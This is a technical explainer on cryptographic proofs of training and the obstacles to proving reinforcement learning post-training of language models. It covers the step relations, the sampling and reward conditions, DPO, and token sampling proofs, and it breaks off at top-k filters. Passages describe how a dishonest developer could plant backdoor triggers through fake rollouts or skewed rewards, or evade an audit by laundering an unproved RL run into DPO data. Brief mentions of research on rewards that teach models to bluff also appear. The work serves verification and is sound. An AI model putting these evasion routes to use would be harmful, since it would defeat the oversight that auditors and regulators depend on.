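# Obstacles to cryptographically proving reinforcement learning post-training of language models

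## What would a proof of reinforcement learning have to show?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Developers first pre-train the network on a very large body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions, work through problems and decline some requests. Post-training now often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a program or a second model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights (the numbers that make up the network) to make high-scoring responses more likely.

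A proof of training is a cryptographic certificate that a model came from a declared training procedure. The developer produces the certificate, and an auditor checks it without seeing the weights or the data and without repeating the computation. Both clients and regulators could use such a proof. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that a client who pays a provider to fine-tune a model receives a file of weights and perhaps a plausible loss curve, neither of which shows that the provider followed the agreed procedure. The European Union's AI Act singles out some models by how much computation went into training them, and *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) observes that enforcement relies on trainers' own reports.

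Researchers have published proofs for running language models and for fine-tuning them on written examples, but nobody appears to have published one for a reinforcement learning run. Comparing exactly what each proof would claim shows why extending them to reinforcement learning is a large step.

### Fine-tuning by example and by reward

Supervised fine-tuning works from written examples, each a prompt with a response that the model should learn to give. Training raises the probability of every token in that response. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, write the quantity to minimise as

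L(θ; x, m) = − Σᵢ mᵢ₊₁ · log p_θ(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁, …, xᵢ)

where θ stands for the weights, x for the tokens of the example, and p_θ for the probability that the model gives to the next token. The mask m is 0 on the prompt and 1 on the response, so only the response counts.

In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own response to a prompt instead of imitating a written one. This response, called a rollout, receives a single number, the reward. The model is called the policy in this setting because it acts by choosing tokens. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) contrasts imitation, which provides a signal at every token, with reinforcement learning, which provides one score for the whole sequence. Two update algorithms recur in this literature. PPO (proximal policy optimization) typically trains another network to predict the eventual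 reward from a partial response. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) omits that network and compares several rollouts for the same prompt.

Two kinds of reinforcement learning differ in where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people usually compare responses, and the developer trains a second neural network, the reward model, on their comparisons so that it can score any response to any prompt. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an ordinary program, the reward checker, scores the response by comparing its final answer with the known one or by running a test suite on the code that the model wrote. "Verifiable" means only that a program can check the response, which gives an outsider no evidence about how the developer trained the model.

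Many runs also keep a reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before the run. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the objective of RLVR as the expected reward minus β · D_KL(policy ‖ reference policy). The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far training has moved the policy from the reference policy, and the constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. A proof for these runs must therefore account for both models.

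### One training step, committed and proved

For example, a model might have a single weight w and predict w · a for an input a. If the weight is 3 and the only training example has input 2 and target 10, the model predicts 6, which is 4 too low. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with a learning rate of 1/16, moves the weight from 3 to 4.

To convince an auditor of this step while keeping the weight and the example secret, the developer first commits to them. A commitment scheme takes a message m and a random value r and returns a short value c, which *ZKBoost* (2026) writes as c ← Com(m; r). The value c reveals nothing useful about m, and the developer cannot later produce a different message that matches c. A cryptographic hash of the message and a random salt can serve as the commitment, and Xia and colleagues commit to their training records this way. For a large dataset,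 the usual tool is a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose single root commits the developer to every entry. The developer can later reveal one entry and show that it matches the root while keeping the rest secret.

In the example the developer publishes a commitment to the old weight w, one to the new weight w′ and one to the training example (a, b). The claim is then that the developer knows values behind these commitments for which

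w′ = w − (1/16) · 2a(wa − b)

This condition and the condition that the values open the commitments together define the relation. Cryptographers define a relation as a set of pairs, each consisting of a public statement and a witness that makes the statement true. Here the public statement consists of the commitments and the learning rate. The witness is everything the developer keeps secret: 3, 4, the pair (2, 10) and the random values inside the commitments. In a real model the witness also includes the activations, the intermediate numbers each layer passes to the next.

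*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for many practical systems, the developer must first express the relation to be proved as additions, multiplications and similar operations in a finite field, the integers modulo a prime. Language models run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, so most existing proofs concern an integer version of the model, and only a few proposals address the floating-point computation itself.

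A usable proof system has four properties, which Liang and colleagues set out for their protocol. Completeness means that an honest developer can always produce a proof that the auditor accepts. Soundness means that a developer who committed to 5 as the new weight has only a negligible chance of getting a proof past the check. Zero knowledge means that the auditor learns only that the step was correct, and nothing else about the 3, the 4 or the example. Succinctness means that the proof is small and the check is fast compared with the computation. *ZKBoost* requires a stronger form of soundness, under which anyone who produces an accepted proof must know a witness. This matters because a commitment that hides its message well can be consistent with many messages, so proving only that suitable values exist would establish almost nothing.

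Recursive composition lets an auditor check one proof for a whole run instead of one for each of its thousands of steps. In the example, the second step moves the weight from 4 to 4.5. Its relation also requires that the developer hold an accepted proof for the first step, and that the new-weight commitment in that proof be the old-weight commitment in this one. Each proof therefore covers all the steps before it, so the auditor checks only the last. Cryptographers call the general technique incrementally verifiable computation, and *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) applies it to deep networks. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) combines the proofs of single steps into one for each pass over the data, then combines those into one for the run. It reports a final proof of about 4 to 6 megabytes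 that an auditor can check in under 200 milliseconds.

The zero-knowledge proof of training goes back to Sanjam Garg and colleagues in 2023. As Liang and colleagues describe it, such a proof shows that a committed model came from running a declared learning algorithm on a committed dataset. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, credits Garg's group with formulating the notion and with early measurements of which parts of training account for most of the overhead. The early protocols handled models about as large as logistic regression. Later authors have used the name more broadly. *zkLLMPoT* has "proof of training" in its subtitle, but it proves a different, useful claim about the score that a finished checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) attains on sequences the auditor picks. It deliberately leaves the training steps out of the statement it proves.

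### The step relation for supervised fine-tuning

The relation for real training must cover more than the toy example's, because the next weights depend on more than the current weights and the batch. The usual optimiser, AdamW, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and two runs with identical weights but different averages will diverge at the next step. Xia and colleagues therefore include in the training state the weights, both sets of averages, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator, the step counters and the position in the data. A dishonest provider can alter anything left out of this state without being detected.

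With the state in that full sense, the step relation for supervised fine-tuning has two lines:

batch = Select(dataset, step number)

next state = Update(state, batch)

The auditor sees commitments to the dataset, the state and the next state, along with the declared program that specifies Select and Update. The witness contains the states themselves, the batch and all intermediate values.

Because the developer commits to the dataset before the first training step, it cannot later add, drop or swap a document without breaking the commitment. Akgül and colleagues extend the commitment to the sources of the data, their licences and the preprocessing, and they prove that each batch came from the committed set by the declared selection rule. The initial state, the dataset and the program then determine the rest of the run, so the developer has no choices left to make during it.

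Every step in the chain needs its own proof, though. Xia and colleagues note that a corrupted state can pass through later steps without making any of them invalid, because each is computed correctly from the altered state before it. A single false step can therefore affect the final model even if every later step passes verification.

### The step relation for reinforcement learning

Now suppose the developer replaces the file of written responses with rollouts. The update keeps its place and two conditions join it, one for each rollout and one for each reward:

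rollout = Sample(weights, prompt, seed)

reward = R(prompt, rollout)

next state = Update(state, reference policy, prompts, rollouts, rewards)

Sample stands for the ordinary process of generating text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a program draws one using a random number, appends it to the text, and repeats. In theory, fixing the seed and the sampling settings also fixes which tokens are drawn. R stands for the reward checker or the reward model, whichever the developer declared.

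The proof needs both conditions. Without the sampling condition, the developer could put any text into the batch and call it a rollout, including a response written by hand to plant a secret trigger phrase. The proof of the update would still pass, because the update's arithmetic is the same wherever the text came from. If the reward condition were missing, the developer could sample honestly but assign any scores it liked, such as a 1 to every rollout that recommends the company's own products.

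Before the run, the developer can commit to the prompts, the rule for the seeds, the sampling settings, the reward and the reference policy, but no longer to the rollouts, which are the data the model trains on. A rollout at step 500 depends on the weights at step 500, which depend on the rollouts at every earlier step, so the developer would have to do the training before committing to it. Rollouts can therefore enter the chain only one step at a time, as the run produces them, and only the sampling condition ties them to what the developer fixed at the outset.

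Liang and colleagues remark that preference training with PPO, GRPO or DPO "only replaces" the loss of supervised fine-tuning with another quantity that one or two passes through the same network can supply. The remark is fair as a description of the update, and for their purpose, which is to evaluate a finished checkpoint, nothing more is necessary. As a guide to proving the run it covers one line of three. (It covers DPO rather better, since direct preference optimization in its standard form trains on a fixed file of preferred and rejected responses and samples nothing.)

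Developers often make several updates from one batch of rollouts, or let generation run ahead of training, so the weights that sampled a response may be a few steps older than those being updated. The relation must then specify which step's weights sampled the response and link the sampling to the commitment for that step. The state should also include PPO's extra network, which predicts rewards, because it also changes during the run.

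The reward may also be random. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which studies when RLVR teaches a model to bluff, includes a reward that is drawn at random for each rollout. When a statement does not follow from the given rules, an honest verdict receives the full reward with a fixed probability and nothing otherwise. A proof of that run would need a committed seed for the reward as well as one for the sampling.

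### Open problem 11

The fullest published list of what a proof of reinforcement learning needs comes from a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. They estimate that a working prototype is about 36 months away. Their architecture is for dense pre-training, in which the network uses all its weights on every token. Before the run, the developer would commit to a training specification, the dataset and the initial weights. During the run, the developer would publish hashes of selected intermediate values while devices on the network recorded the traffic between machines. The auditor would then pick steps at random, and the developer would have to prove that those steps followed the specification. The architecture does not cover reinforcement learning, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues discuss in an appendix as number 11 of thirteen open problems, where they name five extensions.

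| Extension | What it requires | Where it enters the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Seed commitment | The training specification includes a random seed for each rollout and the sampling settings | The seed in Sample |
| Rollout verification | A proof that the stored rollout matches what the committed policy produces from the committed seed | The sampling condition |
| Reference-policy binding | The specification points to the commitment of the frozen reference policy, typically the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning | The reference policy in Update |
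| Reward commitment | A rule-based reward goes into the specification itself; a reward model brings a commitment to its own training run | The reward condition |
| PPO clipping check | A check for each sampled token of whether PPO's limit on changes in probability applies | Inside Update |

PPO limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, and past the limit the token contributes nothing to the gradient. Which tokens are excluded depends on the data, so the developer must prove for each token whether it was excluded. Reward commitment adds a larger requirement when the reward is a trained model. An auditor who wants to know where that model came from needs a second proof of training, and the proof for the policy depends on it. Rule-based rewards avoid this second proof, so the recommended starting point is to use them for mathematics and code, in the style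 of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

They describe each extension as an addition that leaves the basic design unchanged. That may turn out to be right, but there is little evidence for it so far. They list requirements without giving a construction. The extensions also depend on proving the backward pass, the computation that yields the gradients, because every reinforcement learning update needs one. They report that no one has yet proved it for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic, even in pre-training, and they call this the riskiest milestone on their roadmap.

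The entry on rollouts also assumes that a response is a deterministic function of policy and seed, which takes work to achieve on real hardware. The same paper explains that ordinary GPU training gives slightly different numbers from run to run because the order of additions depends on how the chip schedules them. It puts the overhead of removing this variation at 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for training steps on a 7-billion-parameter model. The overhead for generating text may differ, since that is a different workload and often uses different software.

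The list also omits the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than its baseline. PPO and GRPO both use the advantage in place of the raw reward. The list includes no proof that the developer kept all the rollouts rather than only the convenient ones.

### What following the procedure leaves open

If someone solved all of these problems and a developer published a valid proof for a whole run, an auditor would know that the stated training steps took place in the stated order, from the stated starting model, with the stated prompts and reward. This would rule out most of the misconduct that Xia and colleagues list for a dishonest provider, such as skipped updates, altered learning rates and gradients doctored to plant a backdoor.

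How much the auditor learns also depends on how much of the procedure they can see. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training can hide the weights and the data but normally not the procedure, which the checking algorithm effectively contains and which companies often treat as a trade secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep the specification private and publish only its hash. But an auditor who sees only the hash knows only that the developer followed some fixed procedure, which could include a terrible reward. To address this, they would have the developer publish particular claims before the run, such as a limit on total computation or the absence of a reinforcement learning phase, and have the proof of every step enforce them.

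A proof of reinforcement learning would not show that the model is safe or good. Xia and colleagues exclude harmful data from their scope if the provider openly committed to it, because training on it is then part of the agreed procedure. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) prove that a score came from a particular reward model, but say they do not prove that the reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned.

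This limit comes up easily in reinforcement learning, because a small choice in the reward can teach the model a habit that nobody intended. In the logic tasks of *Honesty Is a Race*, a model earns 1 for a valid proof and an adjustable amount b for asserting that a statement is derivable while giving an invalid proof or none. If b is above zero, training rewards bluffing. A proof of procedure would be equally valid at b = 1 and b = 0. It would assure the auditor that the developer used the declared b, but somebody would still have to read the reward function and notice the problem.

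### Published proofs as of 4 December 2026

Three searches of arXiv and one of the wider web, all on 4 December 2026, found no published proof of a reinforcement learning run of a language model. Only the web search covered the Cryptology ePrint Archive, where cryptographers post much of their work, so the searches may have missed a paper there. Peng and colleagues analyse 27 studies from June 2017 to August 2025 and observe that most existing systems deal with supervised learning. Xia and colleagues' November 2026 comparison of training-verification methods includes no system for reinforcement learning.

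*Trustless Feedback* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a five-page conference paper, applies zero-knowledge proofs to crowdsourced RLHF. According to its subtitle, the paper offers privacy and integrity for the crowdsourcing, which would concern the human judgements that go into a reward model. It is unclear from the subtitle whether the proofs also cover the training of the policy.

Published work addresses separate parts of the relation. For rollouts, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a lightweight cryptographic check that responses came from the right checkpoint, which is much weaker than a proof of the sampling condition. Liao and colleagues prove rewards from a reward model, one score at a time. The update has received the most attention, but for supervised training. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves fine-tuning with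 LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, it covers the forward pass, backward pass and parameter update for a single batch, on models of up to 13 billion parameters.

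## Why do supervised fine-tuning and DPO suit existing proof systems better?

The published proofs of neural-network training cover one kind of step, in which the developer runs the model on existing text or images, computes the gradient and updates the weights. Supervised fine-tuning consists entirely of such steps, as does standard direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on existing pairs of better and worse responses. Reinforcement learning contains these steps too, but the model also has to generate text to train on between them.

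### From image classifiers to language models

The early systems worked on images. zkDL, which Haochen Sun and colleagues first released in 2023, proves the forward and backward passes of an image network. According to *VeriLoRA*, it handles networks with tens of millions of parameters and produces a "single-epoch" proof in under a minute. (*VeriLoRA* uses "epoch" for a single update in its own protocol, so it probably means the same here.) According to Liang and colleagues, Kaizen, the recursive system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, takes about 15 minutes to prove each training iteration of VGG-11, an image classifier from 2014.

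In March 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* described proofs of training as feasible for "useful, albeit limited, models". Liang and colleagues are more pessimistic about language models. They take Kaizen's computational overhead as a sign that proving every backward pass is impractical at that scale, and they prove an evaluation of the finished model instead. VeriLoRA weakens that argument a little, because it proves a backward pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. But it handles only one training example at a time, and most of the model's weights never change.

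### How VeriLoRA proves a step

LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a frozen weight matrix W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they hold 65,536 numbers.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls fine-tuning a small adapter the natural starting point for proofs, because the large base model stays fixed. The developer can commit to the base model once for the whole run, and the proof needs no weight gradients or optimiser averages for the frozen matrices. But the proof still has to cover a forward pass through the whole network and a backward pass for every example. In VeriLoRA's measurements, these two passes account for nearly all the proving time, while the adapter update takes at most about 0.2 seconds to prove.

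Most of the work in those passes is matrix multiplication, which VeriLoRA proves with the sumcheck protocol. The protocol represents each matrix as a polynomial that reproduces the matrix's entries at certain points. A claim about the product of two matrices then becomes a claim about a long sum. In each round, the developer sends a short polynomial and receives a random number, which halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. At the end, the auditor needs only one value from each matrix's polynomial, which the developer opens from the commitments. A false product passes only if the random numbers hit one of a few unlucky values in a field of about 2²⁵⁴ elements. In practice, the developer derives the random numbers by hashing the earlier messages, so the developer and auditor don't need to exchange messages in each round.

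Exponentials and activation functions don't reduce to a handful of additions and multiplications, so the developer uses a lookup argument, which proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. VeriLoRA's tables have 65,536 entries, too few for the range of inputs to softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. So it splits each input into five digits. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so five lookups and some multiplications give the exponential of the whole input. The backward pass needs more tables because it also uses the derivatives of the activation functions.

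VeriLoRA reports tests on six models with between 3 and 13 billion parameters, using one Nvidia A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. With a batch of one example, proving a step took from 121.93 seconds for LLaMA-3.2-3B to 249.38 seconds for OPT-13B. Those times exclude the commitments to the model's weights, which took another 156 to 554 seconds, though a developer who keeps the base model frozen should be able to reuse most of that work.

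On the 3-billion-parameter model, *VeriLoRA*'s proof took about 137 times as long as an ordinary training step of 0.89 seconds, or about 310 times as long with the commitments. Both figures are below the slowdown of roughly three orders of magnitude that the paper describes. The tests cover an easy version of fine-tuning, though. The adapters sit only on the value projections, one of several kinds of matrix in each layer, and the update is plain gradient descent without AdamW's running averages. The protocol also draws each batch from the dataset without proving that it followed a rule.

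### A fuller statement with less certain costs

Verifiable Fine-Tuning, the October 2025 system that combines step proofs into one proof for a run, fills most of these gaps. It proves the AdamW update, and in its developers' tests, changing the learning rate or one of AdamW's constants mid-run made the proof fail, as it should. Its reported times are also far lower.

| | VeriLoRA | Verifiable Fine-Tuning |
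|---|---|---|
| Base model | Six models, 3 to 13 billion parameters | No name or size given in the setup |
| Examples per step | 1 | 64, according to the setup |
| Hardware | One 80 GB GPU | A server with two to four 80 GB GPUs |
| Place of the adapters | Value projections | Attention and feed-forward layers |
| Optimiser | Plain gradient descent | AdamW |
| Choice of batch | No proof | Proof against the committed dataset |
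| Proving time per step | 122 to 249 seconds, plus commitments | 16.8 seconds at rank 8, 31.2 seconds at rank 16 |

These times are hard to reconcile. If 16.8 seconds covers a batch of 64 examples, each example takes about a quarter of a second. That is more than 450 times faster than VeriLoRA on its smallest model, even though the examples are 2,048 tokens long and the adapters cover more of the network. A few extra GPUs can't explain that difference. A very small base model might, but the base model isn't named in the setup. The step counts are also inconsistent, since 200,000 training examples in batches of 64 make about 3,100 steps, but an epoch is given as 10,000 steps in the results.

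VeriLoRA is therefore the safer guide to proving time until somebody reproduces the faster results. Verifiable Fine-Tuning is more useful as a description of what a complete proof should contain.

### One preference pair

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 as a way to train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Each training example consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The loss is

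L = − log σ( β · [ (log π(y⁺|x) − log π_ref(y⁺|x)) − (log π(y⁻|x) − log π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the frozen reference policy, and β is a constant that controls how far training can move the policy from the reference. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the same quantity that supervised fine-tuning computes on a written answer.

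Suppose that, partway through training, the two models score one pair as follows.

| Response | Log-probability under the policy | Log-probability under the reference policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −42 | +2 |
| Rejected | −39 | −38 | −1 |

Training has made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The difference between the two changes is 3. Multiplying it by a β of 0.1 gives 0.3, whose sigmoid is about 0.574, so the loss is about 0.554. At the start of training, the policy and the reference policy were identical, so both changes were 0 and the loss was 0.693. The policy still gives the rejected response a slightly higher probability than the chosen one, but the loss has fallen because DPO measures changes from the reference policy.

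To improve further, the developer needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights:

∇L = − β · (1 − σ(0.3)) · [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

The factor in front is about 0.043. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response alone has the gradient −∇log π(y⁺|x). One DPO step on this pair therefore amounts to a supervised step towards the chosen response and another away from the rejected one, both scaled by 0.043. As the policy learns to separate the two responses, the factor shrinks and the pair contributes less to the gradient.

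So a system that can prove a supervised step needs few new parts to prove a DPO step. It has to subtract the four log-probabilities, multiply by β, look up the sigmoid in a table and scale two gradients. It needs the logarithm of the sigmoid only if the developer wants to prove the loss value, because the update uses only the gradient. Verifiable Fine-Tuning lists DPO as a possible variant but reports no results for it.

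Rounding needs more care in DPO than in supervised fine-tuning, because most proof systems round numbers to a fixed precision and DPO depends on small differences between large sums. If rounding shifted the policy's log-probabilities by 0.01 per token, the total for a 500-token response would be off by 5, more than the difference of 3 in the example. Much of the error should cancel if the policy and the reference policy use the same rounded arithmetic, but not if a developer combines reference scores from an ordinary GPU run with policy scores from the rounded model.

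### What the developer can fix in advance

The step relation for offline DPO is nearly the one for supervised fine-tuning:

reference scores = Score(reference policy, pairs)

batch = Select(pairs, reference scores, step number)

next state = Update(state, batch)

The Score line runs the reference policy over both responses in every pair and records their log-probabilities. Because neither the pairs nor the reference policy changes, the developer can prove this line once and commit to the results. If training goes through the data three times, reusing the scores avoids two more rounds of proofs. With a single pass, this doesn't reduce the number of proofs, but the developer can still prove the scores before training starts and in any order. With LoRA, the reference policy is often the base model with the adapters switched off, so the existing commitment to the frozen weights covers it.

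In DPO, the order of the two responses in the data already records the preference, so the relation doesn't call a reward checker or a reward model. The commitment fixes this order before the run, which prevents a developer from choosing the preferred response after seeing how training goes.

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO usually involve some randomness because they shuffle their data, but existing proof systems can handle it. In Verifiable Fine-Tuning, a public seed and the step number determine each batch, so the auditor can work out which examples the developer had to use. If the developer wants to hide which examples were chosen, the system can prove the selection privately, which adds about 6 per cent to the proving time. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* also describes proofs for differentially private training, which show that the developer clipped each example's gradient and added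 the declared random noise.

The random draws in supervised fine-tuning and DPO don't depend on what the model has learned, so a seed can select a training example without anyone running the network. In reinforcement learning, each token of a rollout can be sampled only after the current policy has assigned a probability to every candidate. Each random choice therefore requires a large computation, and the sampled token becomes training data.

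Rounding also causes fewer problems when the training data are fixed. Verifiable Fine-Tuning reports that its rounded arithmetic raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3 per cent compared with ordinary LoRA training. A developer might reasonably accept that increase and declare the rounded version to be the training procedure, and the training examples would be the same either way. In reinforcement learning, a slightly different probability can change a token and then the rest of the response, so the rounded and unrounded runs train on different text.

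Liang and colleagues remark that preference training only replaces the supervised loss, which almost completely describes offline DPO but not PPO or GRPO. Offline DPO needs two forward passes per preference pair if the reference scores are already available, and four if they are not.

Open problem 11 in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* misleadingly groups DPO with methods whose rollouts depend on the model. That is true of some versions of DPO but not of the standard offline one. A developer who relied on this grouping might put off proving an offline DPO run until there was a way to prove sampling, even though the run has no sampling to prove. The harder part of proving such a run is the backward pass, which supervised fine-tuning also needs.

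### Where the pairs come from

A proof of an offline DPO run starts from the committed pairs and doesn't cover how the developer got them. Sometimes people write or compare the responses, but a developer can also have one model write several responses to each prompt and another model judge which is best. The commitment shows that nobody changed the pairs afterwards, but not that the named model wrote the responses or that the judge followed its instructions. The data manifest in Verifiable Fine-Tuning can record a source for every example, but that record is still the developer's own account.

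This means a developer could get around the proof by training a model with an undisclosed reward, having that model write the chosen responses, and then running DPO on a fresh copy of the base model. The DPO proof would be valid, but much of the final model's behaviour would come from a reinforcement learning run that no proof covers. The same method works with supervised fine-tuning. An auditor who cares about the reward would have to ask for a proof of how the responses were made, and that proof would have to cover the sampling and reward conditions.

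Some developers build sampling into DPO. In iterative DPO, they repeatedly sample responses from the current policy, have a judge turn them into pairs, and train on those pairs. Suppose a run has three rounds, each with 10,000 prompts and two responses per prompt. A full proof must then cover 60,000 sampled responses and 30,000 judgements. If the developer samples eight responses to each prompt and keeps only the best and the worst, the proof must cover 240,000 samples, because the auditor can't check that selection without the discarded responses.

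Iterative DPO still suits proof systems somewhat better than PPO or GRPO with fresh rollouts at every step. The samples in this example come from only three versions of the weights, and the pairs stay fixed within each round, so the developer can commit to them and their reference scores before training on them. Online DPO loses most of that advantage because it draws new responses from the current policy for each batch. Its loss is still easy to prove, but its data raise the same problem as any other rollouts.

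### Can offline training replace reinforcement learning for reasoning?

Offline DPO does not seem to teach a model to reason as well as reinforcement learning does, so developers who want a provable run would probably lose performance by switching to it. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: offline DPO, online DPO, GRPO and semi-online DPO, which updates the sampling model only once every so many steps. The tasks included mathematics problems with answers that a program could check. The other three methods performed about equally well, and all of them clearly beat offline DPO.

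In that comparison, the choice between DPO and GRPO mattered much less than whether the model trained on its own recent responses. This makes the run harder to prove, because existing proofs of training don't cover fresh responses. The semi-online result suggests that a developer can sample from slightly old weights without losing much performance, which would reduce the number of model versions that a proof has to track. Each response would still need its own proof of sampling.

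Supervised fine-tuning, an offline method, can do well on reasoning if the examples are good enough. In its 2025 report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Fine-tuning on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 gave a score of 72.6 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 47.0 per cent for large-scale reinforcement learning applied directly to the smaller model. But DeepSeek-R1 had learned to produce those solutions through reinforcement learning. A proof of the fine-tuning would cover only the final stage, which takes relatively little compute, and would leave out the reinforcement learning run that trained DeepSeek-R1.

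Both comparisons used models that are small and old by current standards, and better preference pairs might narrow the gap that Lanchantin and colleagues found. For now, training offline makes a run much easier to prove, but the developer probably has to accept weaker reasoning or train on reasoning generated by a model whose own training remains unproved.

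## Can the sampling of a rollout be proved?

A developer can prove that it sampled tokens correctly if it does not control the random numbers and the proof can reproduce the sampler's arithmetic. Most published proofs of language-model inference leave out the random draw. They show that the network computed its scores correctly, and some also show that the chosen token had the highest score. The sampling condition, rollout = Sample(weights, prompt, seed), requires proof of the draw as well, because in reinforcement learning the developer picks tokens partly by chance. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a November preprint by an independent researcher, gives the most developed proof of the draw.

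### One token, step by step

Suppose the policy has to continue "The weather today is", and its vocabulary has only four tokens: "sunny", "cold", "wet" and "odd". The network's last layer produces a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for the current position. Multiplying the hidden state by the output matrix, which has one row per token, gives each token a score, called a logit.

The sampler divides the logits by the temperature, which makes the choice more random when above 1 and less random when below 1. Softmax then takes the exponential of each scaled logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. A filter may remove unlikely tokens, and the sampler uses a random number to pick one of the rest.

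| Step | In the example | Kind of operation | What the proof checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 5.00, 4.49, 3.80, 2.70 | Matrix product | The product, by sumcheck |
| Temperature | 1, so no change | Multiplication by a constant | The product and its rounding |
| Exponentials | 1,000, 600, 301, 100 | Lookup | Each input and output appear together in a public table |
| Probabilities | 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | Division | The claimed quotient is the exact one, correctly rounded |
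| Filter | None | Sorting or comparison | A sorted copy of the list, or a threshold |
| Random number | 0.79 | Keyed hash | The number follows from the seed and the position |
| Token | "cold" | Comparison | The random number falls in the token's interval |

The table gives the exponentials in thousandths, computed after subtracting the largest logit from every logit. This keeps the numbers in range and leaves the probabilities unchanged. To prove that 5.00 is the largest, the developer shows that it is one of the logits and that none of the others exceeds it. A lookup then converts the amount by which each logit falls below 5.00 (0, 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30) into the corresponding exponential.

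VeriLoRA keeps this table short by splitting each input into digits. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) instead rewrites the exponential as a power of two. The whole-number part of the exponent only shifts the binary digits of the result, so the table has to cover only the fractional part. *NANOZK*, a system that proves a model layer by layer, also uses lookup tables for softmax and reports no measurable loss of accuracy on models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

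Division with rounding has no direct equivalent in a finite field. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has the developer supply the answer and prove only that it is correct. In the example, "cold" has a weight of 600 out of a total of 2,001, which rounds to 30 hundredths. The proof shows that 2 × 600 × 100 = 120,000 lies between 2,001 × 59 = 118,059 and 2,001 × 61 = 122,061. 30 is the only whole number that would pass. This takes one range check, while earlier methods needed hundreds or thousands of constraints.

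Wang's work and that of Qu and colleagues both use softmax inside attention, the part of each layer that combines information from different tokens. The same constraints would work for a softmax over the vocabulary, but it would have far more entries. In zkGPT's tests, an attention softmax covers at most 32 entries, while GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257.

### Drawing with a single random number

To pick a token, the sampler can lay the probabilities end to end. "Sunny" takes the interval from 0 to 0.50, "cold" from 0.50 to 0.80, "wet" from 0.80 to 0.95 and "odd" from 0.95 to 1. The random number 0.79 falls in the second interval, so the token is "cold". This method is called inverse-CDF sampling because the running total of the probabilities is the cumulative distribution function (CDF). The proof needs the running totals and two comparisons, which show that 0.79 is at least 0.50 and less than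 0.80.

The developer can skip the division in softmax by multiplying the random number by the total weight. With a random number of 0.79 and a total weight of 2,001, the product is about 1,581, which lies between the running totals 1,000 and 1,600.

Suppose coarser arithmetic moves the boundary between "cold" and "wet" from 0.80 to 0.785. The same random number now picks "wet". The chance of such a change equals the size of the shift, so a shift of 0.001 changes about one draw in a thousand. With a shift of that size at every token, a rollout of 1,000 tokens would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one change. A developer who samples in floating point and proves the rollout in integers would therefore often fail to prove an honest rollout, unless the proof allows for the difference.

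The random number also needs a proof, because a developer who could choose it after seeing the logits could pick any token. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar, 2026) proposes a blockchain whose miners run AI models instead of solving hash puzzles, so it has to prevent miners from choosing convenient randomness. Its relation takes all the randomness of a run as an input. A verifiable random function computes each random-looking value from a base seed and the step number, along with a proof that the value is correct. Once the weights, prompt and random values are fixed, only one response satisfies the relation.

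This is the form that the sampling condition needs for a rollout. It still leaves open who chooses the base seed.

### Top-k and top-p filters

A top-k filter keeps the k most likely tokens. A top-p filter keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Ordinary software often sorts the vocabulary to find these groups, and Wang shows how to prove that a sort was done correctly.

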